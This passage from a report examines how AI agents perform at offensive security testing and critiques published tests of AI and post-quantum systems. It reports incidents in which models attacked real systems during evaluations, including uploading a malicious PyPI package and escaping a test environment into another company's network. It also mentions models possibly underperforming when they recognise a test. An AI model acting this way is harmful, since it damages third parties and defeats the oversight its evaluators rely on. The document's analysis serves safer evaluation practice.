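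Open models can also be very cheap. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if some of them get past the point where the model usually stalls. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was already behind the best when it was released.

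### AI agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a real network instead of a range. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. They all had a student's account and the same kind of attack computer. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

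The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others, writes specific instructions for each job, and can run several jobs at once. A separate component checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding for severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw, and added points for the technical difficulty of detecting the flaw and of exploiting it. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. Suppose a critical flaw is worth 4 points for detection and 5 for exploitation. A tester who exploits it gets 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 points, and one who only confirms it gets 4 − 1 + 8 = 11.

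| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a simpler agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. ARTEMIS's main weakness was false alarms. Across its two versions, 7 of 22 findings were wrong, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. Someone has to investigate each false finding, much as maintainers of public software sort through AI-written bug reports. ARTEMIS also had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. That probably mattered less here than it would at the clinic, because most of the university's machines ran Unix-based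 systems that an agent can control by typing commands.

The scaffold made a large difference, as the three GPT-5 agents in the table scored from 19.4 to 53.2. The scaffold mattered little on a common benchmark of isolated hacking challenges, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS kept going. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals, so a refusal by one product is weak evidence that its model is safe from misuse.

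Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional tester. The $18 presumably excludes the cost of having a researcher watch the agents the whole time and of checking their findings. A fairer comparison for the clinic would be the full cost of finding each confirmed flaw.

The study measured how many flaws each tester found. No tester had to obtain a particular secret, so the results can't show whether ARTEMIS would have reached a key server. The professionals found 49 different flaws in total, most of which only one or two of them noticed, so the network probably had many more. The conditions favoured the attackers, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have interrupted. The models date from 2025, so the ranking probably understates what agents can do now.

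### Intrusions outside the laboratory

Real intrusions show what attackers do with AI, but outsiders usually learn only what a victim, an investigator or an AI company chooses to disclose. Some of these disclosures are much better confirmed than others.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025. Based on its own investigation, Anthropic described it as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, also mentions an August 2026 case in which suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. This second case is weaker evidence because the attackers' identity and their use of AI are both uncertain.

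The evidence is stronger for the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which OpenAI itself disclosed. Booz Allen says the model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network. This shows that a model can carry out a complete intrusion against a real target, though this one had been assigned a hacking exercise and had its developer's resources behind it. In the Chainalysis breach, the victim itself said the attack was AI-driven.

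The NCSC has a wider view because many organisations report incidents to it. It said in November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that attackers are using agent frameworks designed for red teaming, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

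None of the weaknesses the NCSC saw attackers exploit were new, and it thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. In Zero Energy, models broke into a network that followed many good practices, but AISI was testing the strongest models with their safeguards removed, while the NCSC was describing what criminals do now with the tools they have. The clinic should fix the basic problems first, since attackers are exploiting them today, but it shouldn't assume that this will be enough in a year.

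### Where a range differs from the clinic

A range differs from a real network in ways that can make an attacker look either more or less dangerous.

| On a typical range | At the clinic | Effect on the attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| No defenders respond | Staff may cut the intruder off | Too high |
| Noise costs nothing | A noisy search may set off an alarm | Too high |
| The builders planted a way in | There may be no complete route | Too high |
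| There are no employees to deceive | A caller can trick the help desk | Too low |
| The agent stops at a fixed budget | A gang can keep paying | Too low |
| The agent has no internet access | A gang can download tools and look things up | Too low |
| The network is small and tidy | Old machines and files get in the way, but also add weaknesses | Could go either way |
| The model may recognise a test | The target is real | Could go either way |

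The absence of defenders may matter most. AISI says its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step range in 60% of runs, and defenders would have a 5% chance of catching it at each step. If those chances are independent, it gets through all 32 steps unnoticed 19% of the time (0.95^32), so it completes the range undetected in only about 12% of runs. The NCSC says today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, although future ones may be quieter. However, the alerting system AISI tried on a copy of its own platform flagged nothing. If the clinic's detector is no better, a score from an undefended range may be about right.

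Detection is useful only if someone responds in time. Suppose the clinic's detector raises an alarm three hours into an overnight attack and nobody looks at it for another eight, which gives the intruder 11 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, so at that pace the staff would have interrupted more than half the runs, but the fastest run would have finished long before they arrived. The testers can measure whether the staff respond fast enough by counting a theft only if the agent gets the record before the staff would have stopped it.

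Planted weaknesses create a different problem, because the builders of a range know the route exists and may make it unusually clear without meaning to. A copy of a working system avoids this because its mistakes are genuine. AISI spent two weeks using models to search a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. A copy may still lack the clutter of the original, such as ten years of shared folders that could contain thousands of useless files and a forgotten password.

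Attackers can make up for some of an agent's weaknesses by spending more to run it. AISI found that agents' performance on its earlier ranges would probably have kept improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for the newest models. Its test therefore stops some agents that a determined gang would leave running.

A model that recognises a test might hold back and look less capable than it is, or it might attack more freely because it believes nobody can get hurt. Anthropic investigated this after Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during an exercise. Researchers edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation, then let the model continue. It acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. In that case, the model's willingness to attack did not depend on believing the target was fake. In some of the original runs,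 though, models had tried to stop the task, so a tester should check whether a run failed because the model lacked skill or because it refused.

### Keeping the agent inside

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models in that exercise could reach real systems because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

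AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents acted against real people in July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests before resuming most of them around the start of October. Later in October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

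Isolation makes a test somewhat less realistic because a real attacker would have internet access. The clinic's testers can recover much of the realism by putting copies of common tools and public documentation inside the range. They should also check the isolation before each set of runs by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's computer. In Anthropic's case, the testers had told the models there was no internet connection, but apparently nobody had checked.

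## Published tests of combined systems and how they are reported

The clinic would learn most from a published test of a system like its own, in which machine learning watches the network and post-quantum encryption protects the data. Three research projects come close, two led by researchers at the University of Oxford and one by a team at VIT University in India. The researchers report encouraging results, but readers cannot check many of them.

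### AI attacks on quantum key distribution

*Red Teaming Generative AI/NLP, the BB84 quantum cryptography protocol* (Radanliev, De Roure and Santos, 2023) proposes using AI models to attack BB84 and NIST's post-quantum algorithms. The plan was to simulate BB84 on ordinary computers and train language models to play both honest users and attackers. The abstract describes research "conducted over five years", but most of the paper is in the future tense and gives five years as the time the work would take.

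The training data was to come from the arXiv archive of scientific papers, the Penn Treebank (English sentences labelled with their grammar) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). A model might learn about known attacks on BB84 from the scientific papers, but it would mostly learn English from the other two collections.

Radanliev (2025), in *Red Teaming Quantum-Resistant Cryptographic Standards*, turned the plan into a seven-stage framework. Testers model the threat, set up the environment, train the AI models, run simulated attacks, look for anomalies, analyze any successful attack, and fix the weakness and refine the system. The framework includes eight ways of testing BB84, and Radanliev gives a limitation for each.

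| Approach | What the testers do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penetration testing | Try standard tools on the software that runs BB84 | May overlook attacks specific to quantum systems |
| AI-driven red teaming | Let a model generate attacks and adapt them | Depends on the model and its training data, and may raise false alarms |
| Quantum exploit simulation | Introduce faults into a simulated key exchange | Covers only what people know about such attacks, and needs suitable hardware |
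| Cryptographic assessment | Check the proof, the randomness and the error correction | May miss flaws in a particular product |
| Attacks on AI components | Mislead a model that helps to run the exchange | Needs good training examples |
| Protocol fuzzing | Feed in large numbers of altered inputs | Takes a lot of computing |
| Side-channel simulation | Look for secrets in timing, power use and radio emissions | Depends heavily on the hardware and on precise measurement |
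| Anomaly detection | Watch for departures from normal behaviour | May slow the response |

This is a sensible list of things to try, but the results are harder to use. Radanliev reports finding "critical failure points within the BB84 protocol" but does not describe any of them or give the number of runs or error rates.

The significance of the failures depends on where they occurred. A failure in the protocol itself would overturn a security proof that physicists have relied on for decades, while a failure in a simulated detector would be much less surprising, since bright light has defeated real ones. If one of the framework's two fuzzers, AFL and libFuzzer, crashed the simulator, the bug would be in the simulator and might have nothing to do with BB84 or any real device.

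To make a finding reproducible, researchers would need to describe the simulated device and what the eavesdropper did to it, and report how much of the key she learned and how many errors she caused. For example, if an AI model learned as much of the key as an eavesdropper who measures every photon, but caused an error rate of 5% instead of 25%, other researchers could use these details to try to repeat the attack.

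### A test suite for AI applications

*Collaborative penetration testing suite for emerging generative AI algorithms* (Radanliev, 2025) provides many more numbers. The project aimed to combine tools that find flaws in generative AI systems with encryption that would protect those systems from quantum computers. The tests ran on an isolated network at Oxford, mostly over six months, and covered web applications as well as AI systems.

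The suite includes dynamic tests that attack a running program, static tests that examine its source code, and interactive tests that monitor it from the inside as it runs. A blockchain log, a shared record designed to expose any later change, stores what the testers found and did. Lattice-based encryption protects databases, connections and logins. AI models attack the system with phishing messages, misleading inputs and simulated quantum decryption.

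Radanliev reports that 65% of the AI-written phishing attacks and 40% of the attempts to mislead AI models succeeded. The encryption withstood every simulated quantum attack.

The first two figures mean little without the number of attempts. Radanliev (2025) also posted a preprint under the same title, which includes a table of the attacks. The table lists 3 "total attacks", 65 phishing attacks, 40 attacks on AI models and 0 quantum decryption attempts. These cannot all be counts. Most likely 65 and 40 are the percentages again, and 3 is the number of kinds of attack. The 0 would then be the success rate of the quantum attacks, but a reader who took it as a count would conclude that nobody attempted one.

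If 13 out of 20 phishing messages succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be from 41% to 85%. With 650 out of 1,000, the range would be 62% to 68%. What counted as success is also unclear. Radanliev mentions messages getting past email filters, which does not mean they deceived anyone, but also concludes that users need to be more aware. Without a comparison with messages written by people, the result cannot show how much the AI contributed.

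Radanliev gives Shor's algorithm as an example of a quantum attack, but it does not apply to lattice encryption. If the simulation used it, the perfect score against quantum attacks means little. The article also mentions "critical gaps in key exchange mechanisms" under simulated quantum threats, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect score.

### What the suite counted

The dynamic tests found 53 flaws in five web applications and the static tests found 112 in source code, for a total of 165. In the summary, Radanliev says the same two methods found more than 300 in the first 30 days. Adding the 87 flaws from interactive testing raises the total to only 252.

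The severity ratings in Radanliev's preprint are strange because the counts of flaws at each level of severity match the counts of flaws of each type, in the same order.

| Test | Flaws by type | Flaws by severity |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 10 SQL injection, 15 cross-site scripting, 8 cross-site request forgery, 20 other | 10 critical, 15 high, 8 medium, 20 low |
| Static | 30 insecure coding, 20 logic errors, 62 potential backdoors | 30 critical, 20 high, 62 medium, 0 low |
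| Interactive | 25 insecure data handling, 18 access control, 44 encryption flaws | 25 critical, 18 high, 44 medium, 0 low |

Someone seems more likely to have copied the first set of numbers into the second than to have used a rule that gave every flaw of one type the same rating. Such a rule could also produce this pattern, but it would make every case of insecure coding critical and every potential backdoor only medium, which few security specialists would accept.

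The abstract's best-known figure, a 70% reduction in high-severity flaws within two weeks, depends on these ratings. According to the detailed account of the dynamic tests, developers resolved 70% of all flaws in two weeks, whatever their severity. The account of the static tests reports that high-severity flaws fell by 50% over three months. These are three different results, and readers can't tell which one the abstract's figure refers to.

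Radanliev's summary table also includes numbers that are not counts of flaws. It lists all 500 entries in the blockchain log as issues or logs and assigns each a severity, although only 200 record flaws, while 150 record repairs and 150 record changes to the system. It does the same with the 260 places where the suite installed post-quantum encryption. The row for the AI red team gives a total of 3 but also lists 105 critical or high-severity issues (65 plus 40).

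These mistakes carry over into the costs. Radanliev divides the red-team simulations' estimated cost of $138,000 by 3 to get $46,000 per flaw, but reports elsewhere in the article that the simulations found 20 previously undetected flaws, which would make it $6,900 each. Blockchain logging appears to cost only $430 per flaw because Radanliev divides $215,000 by all 500 log entries. Only 200 of those entries record flaws, and dividing by 200 gives $1,075 per flaw. Other methods had already found those flaws before the log recorded them.

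The article also credits blockchain logging with 90 resolutions a day. That figure is 450 resolved items divided by five days, the average time taken to resolve one. The 450 items were resolved over six months, or about two and a half a day. Radanliev based the costs on comparable deployments and suppliers' prices and consulted ten experts from Cisco about them, but these errors evidently went unnoticed in the consultation.

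Radanliev's article has no separate section on limitations but does mention some. The red-team simulations need expensive computing and an analyst's time. Logging efficiency fell from 100% to 87% when the dataset grew, and the detection rate for attacks on AI models dropped by 20% in large deployments. Radanliev also points to a public repository of code snippets, configuration files and documentation. These can help others set up the same tools, but to resolve the contradictions they would need a record of each attack and each flaw.

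The most informative part of Radanliev's paper may be a three-month pilot at a financial firm that used AI models to forecast markets and write reports. The testers identified more than 140 flaws and replaced RSA with post-quantum encryption on internal connections. The simulated red team found five previously unknown ways to attack the firm's models, using malicious instructions and manipulated training data. The firm then added training against such attacks to its rules for managing models. Five working attacks are a valuable finding even without a success rate, but Radanliev does not name the firm or describe the attacks in enough detail for anyone to reproduce them.

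### A digital twin with post-quantum encryption

*Quantum-safe cyber digital twin architectures for proactive threat forecasting and adaptive defense* (Somasundaram, Thirunavukkarasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system much closer to the clinic's. A digital twin, here a constantly updated software copy of the network, feeds data to a machine-learning model that predicts attacks. When the model predicts one, a controller isolates the affected machine and reroutes traffic. Kyber protects the system's keys, and Dilithium, a post-quantum signature scheme, authenticates its messages. The model is "quantum-inspired", meaning it borrows mathematics from quantum computing but runs on ordinary hardware.

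The researchers built a virtual network with the program Mininet and attacked it with Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack tools. They trained the model on 70% of CICIDS2017, the traffic recording with many wrong labels, and tested it on the rest. They ran every experiment 30 times.

| Method | Accuracy | Detection delay | How much shorter the new system's delay was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional intrusion detection | 87.2% | 420 ms | 57% |
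| Digital twin for industrial devices | 93.1% | 312 ms | 42% |
| CyberDefender, a neural-network detector | 94.8% | 300 ms | 39% |
| Moving-target defence | 92.3% | 280 ms | 35% |
| Plain digital twin | 92.1% | 265 ms | 31% |
| New system | 96.5% | 182 ms | – |

In the abstract, Somasundaram and colleagues report a 35% improvement over a "traditional reactive approach", but that figure comes from the comparison with moving-target defence, which keeps changing a network's configuration so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned about it. The improvement is 31% over the plain digital twin, the most useful baseline because it has the same basic design but neither the prediction model nor the post-quantum encryption. Their effects cannot be separated in this comparison, but encryption is very unlikely to have made detection faster.

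Two of the baselines also have inconsistent dataset labels. In one table, CyberDefender's scores come from NSL-KDD, an older dataset, and those for moving-target defence come from a custom dataset. In another table, both methods have the same accuracy and delay, but the dataset is listed as CICIDS2017 and all methods supposedly ran under identical conditions. Different datasets would hardly ever give identical scores, so at least one table is probably mislabelled. If the first table is right, the methods faced different attacks and the comparison is worth little.

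The other headline figure, a 40% improvement in "adaptive response", has no clear baseline. Somasundaram and colleagues give each method its own improvement, from 10% upwards, without explaining what it is measured against. One table gives traditional intrusion detection, which would be the natural baseline, an improvement of 20%, and another gives it none.

The researchers reported a 35% reduction in delay, with a margin of 2.1 points, and found the difference statistically significant. Repeating an experiment 30 times in the same virtual network shows that the result is stable there, but it doesn't correct for wrong labels or show what would happen on another network.

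An accuracy of 96.5% is also less impressive than it sounds. About 80% of the flows in CICIDS2017 are normal traffic, so a program that labeled every flow normal would be about 80% accurate. Many detectors have scored above 99% on the same dataset.

The 182 milliseconds may leave out part of the delay a real defender would face. A detector that uses a summary of a whole connection has to wait for the connection to end, which can take minutes, and the timing may have started only after that. Either way, saving a tenth of a second could help against a sudden flood of traffic but would hardly matter against an intruder who needs hours to find the clinic's records.

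Somasundaram and colleagues tested the cryptography much less than the detector. Their threat model includes attackers with quantum computers, but they leave tests against such attackers, even simulated ones, to future work. They measured an average encryption time of 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 for the traditional system. They also report that their system outperformed lattice-based cryptography on speed and resistance to quantum attacks. Kyber and Dilithium are themselves lattice-based, so this comparison is not useful unless readers know which other scheme or software the researchers used.

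Somasundaram and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. They acknowledge that a simulated network cannot reproduce the randomness of live traffic, and that keeping the twin up to date takes a lot of memory and processing power. They plan to test the system on real networks and to publish the code, which would let others check the disputed baselines.

### Attacks that cross from one part to the other

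None of the three projects describes an attack that compromises the cryptography first and then the AI, or the reverse. Such attacks are the main reason to test a combined system as a whole. In the digital twin, for instance, an attacker with a stolen signing key might send false reports that the network was quiet. The signatures would be valid, and the model would never receive the data that could reveal the theft.

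The clinic could test its detector in this way if its sensors sign their traffic reports. The testers would stage 40 thefts without the signing key, then 40 more in which they use the key to sign false reports. If the detector caught 38 thefts in the first set and three in the second, its protection would depend almost entirely on keeping that key secret. Testing the signatures and the detector separately would not reveal this.

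Some narrower studies do test AI and cryptography together. TEE.fail describes an attack that stole a key from a processor and used it to make an unprotected chatbot look protected. Microsoft's Whisper Leak shows that the way chatbots stream their replies weakens the protection encryption gives them. Both studies are also better reported. Whisper Leak, for example, gives enough detail for a reader to work out how fragile its most striking result is.

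### What a test report should contain

The gaps in the three projects suggest a checklist. Most of the items take a sentence or a number.

| Item | What to report | A problem it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that some possible result would have contradicted | "Failure points" that might be in BB84, a device or the simulator |
| Versions | The exact models, software and settings | A comparison with an unnamed lattice scheme |
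| Attacker and budget | What the attacker knew and could reach, with limits on time, money and attempts | AI attackers whose effort nobody can judge |
| Denominators | The number of attempts behind every percentage | 65% of an unknown number of phishing attacks |
| Failed attempts | Every attack tried, including those that got nowhere | Failures in BB84 with no number of runs |
| Baseline | A simpler alternative, tested under the same conditions | Identical scores on supposedly different datasets |
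| Uncertainty | A range for each rate, and what the range covers | A narrow margin that applies to one virtual network |
| Fixes | Whether the same attack still works after the repair | A 40% success rate against AI models with no later figure |
| Data and code | A record of each attempt that others can recount | Flaw types that reappear as severities |
| What was not tested | Components and attackers left out, stated beside the main result | A "quantum-safe" system that faced no quantum attacker |

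Fixes deserve more attention than they usually get. Radanliev describes follow-up scans to check that repairs to source code had worked, which is good practice. A scan is weaker evidence that an AI model has been repaired, because a model trained to resist one misleading input may still fail on a slightly different one. Testers should therefore repeat the original attack and also let the attacker adapt to the repair.

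Reporting the uncertainty can change whether a result shows that a system meets its limit. If the clinic's detector catches 38 of 40 staged thefts, its observed miss rate is 5%, which is below the limit of one missed theft in ten. But the 95% upper bound on its miss rate, calculated in the same way as for the forty failed attacks on the assistant, is about 15%, so the test does not show that the detector meets the limit. With two misses, the testers would need at least 61 staged thefts to bring the bound down to 10%.

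The report on that test could be very short. It might state that testers with full details of the detector staged 40 thefts of 600 invented records each, that the detector missed two, and that the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. It would also give the detector's version and the result for the simple rule based on traffic volume, and mention that nobody tried to steal the records slowly over several weeks.

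### What existing standards cover

Testers can start from NIST's technical guide to security testing, SP 800-115 (2008), which covers how to plan, run and follow up a test. It is strong on scope, permission and safe handling of results. Radanliev objects that it does not address the manipulation of AI models, quantum decryption or systems that keep learning. That criticism is fair, given the guide's age. A bigger gap for the clinic is that the guide does not specify how many attempts testers need against a component that fails only some of the time.

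ISO/IEC 17825 is an international standard for testing whether cryptographic modules, the chips and programs that carry out encryption, leak secrets through side channels. It relies on statistical tests, such as comparing average measurements, and specifies how much data testers should collect more precisely than any other existing rule. But it covers only the module, so a key server could pass and still release its keys to an AI assistant that an intruder has tricked.

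TIBER-EU, which the European Union's central banks introduced in 2018, comes closest to a full red-team exercise. EU law now requires similar tests from selected financial firms, normally every three years. Testers work on a firm's live systems and imitate attackers that threaten it. Afterwards the firm gives its regulator a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the flaws. This reporting covers the attacker, the scope and the repairs well, but nobody can calculate a success rate from one long campaign. The detailed results also normally stay with the firm and its regulators, so other organisations learn little from them.

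The clinic could use SP 800-115 to organise its test, ISO/IEC 17825 for any hardware that might be stolen, and the European approach for the full exercise. It would have to add its own repeated trials of the AI components and its own attacks that cross between those components and the cryptography.

### What testers can withhold

Testers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Instructions for breaking into a key server would help thieves until the owner repairs it, and the record of a test may contain real passwords or patients' questions. But a report can omit all of this and still state the claim, the attacker's budget, the number of attempts and whether the repair worked. Criminals might infer even from a success rate that an approach is worth trying, so a short delay in publishing it can be reasonable too. An agreed publication date stops the owner from extending the delay indefinitely.

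An independent reviewer can examine the details while they remain secret. The reviewer should state publicly what they saw and whether they repeated the attack, because "validated" can cover very different amounts of checking. For example, the experts Radanliev consulted commented on the costs, but that does not mean anyone counted the attacks again.

Some claims allow a stronger check that reveals nothing about the method. Suppose testers say they can forge a product's signatures using only its public key. An outsider creates a new key pair on the product, sends the testers the public key and chooses a message for them to sign. If they return a valid signature, the attack works on that key. Anthropic and OpenAI could use a check like this for the weaknesses they announced in December, but only if the attacks require little enough computation to carry out. To check a claim from a test of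 a whole network, the reviewer can place a newly invented patient record in the encrypted database and ask the testers what the record contains.

Testers can also prove that they did not change their report after finishing it. They publish a hash of the full report on the day they finish. When they release the report, anyone can hash it again and see whether the two hashes match. If the report is short enough for someone to guess its contents, the testers should add a long random number before hashing it.

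A published hash provides much of what Radanliev's blockchain log does, at almost no cost. Both can show that a record has not changed since it was written, but not that it was correct. For example, if a tester enters a percentage in a column meant for counts, a tamper-proof log will preserve the mistake.
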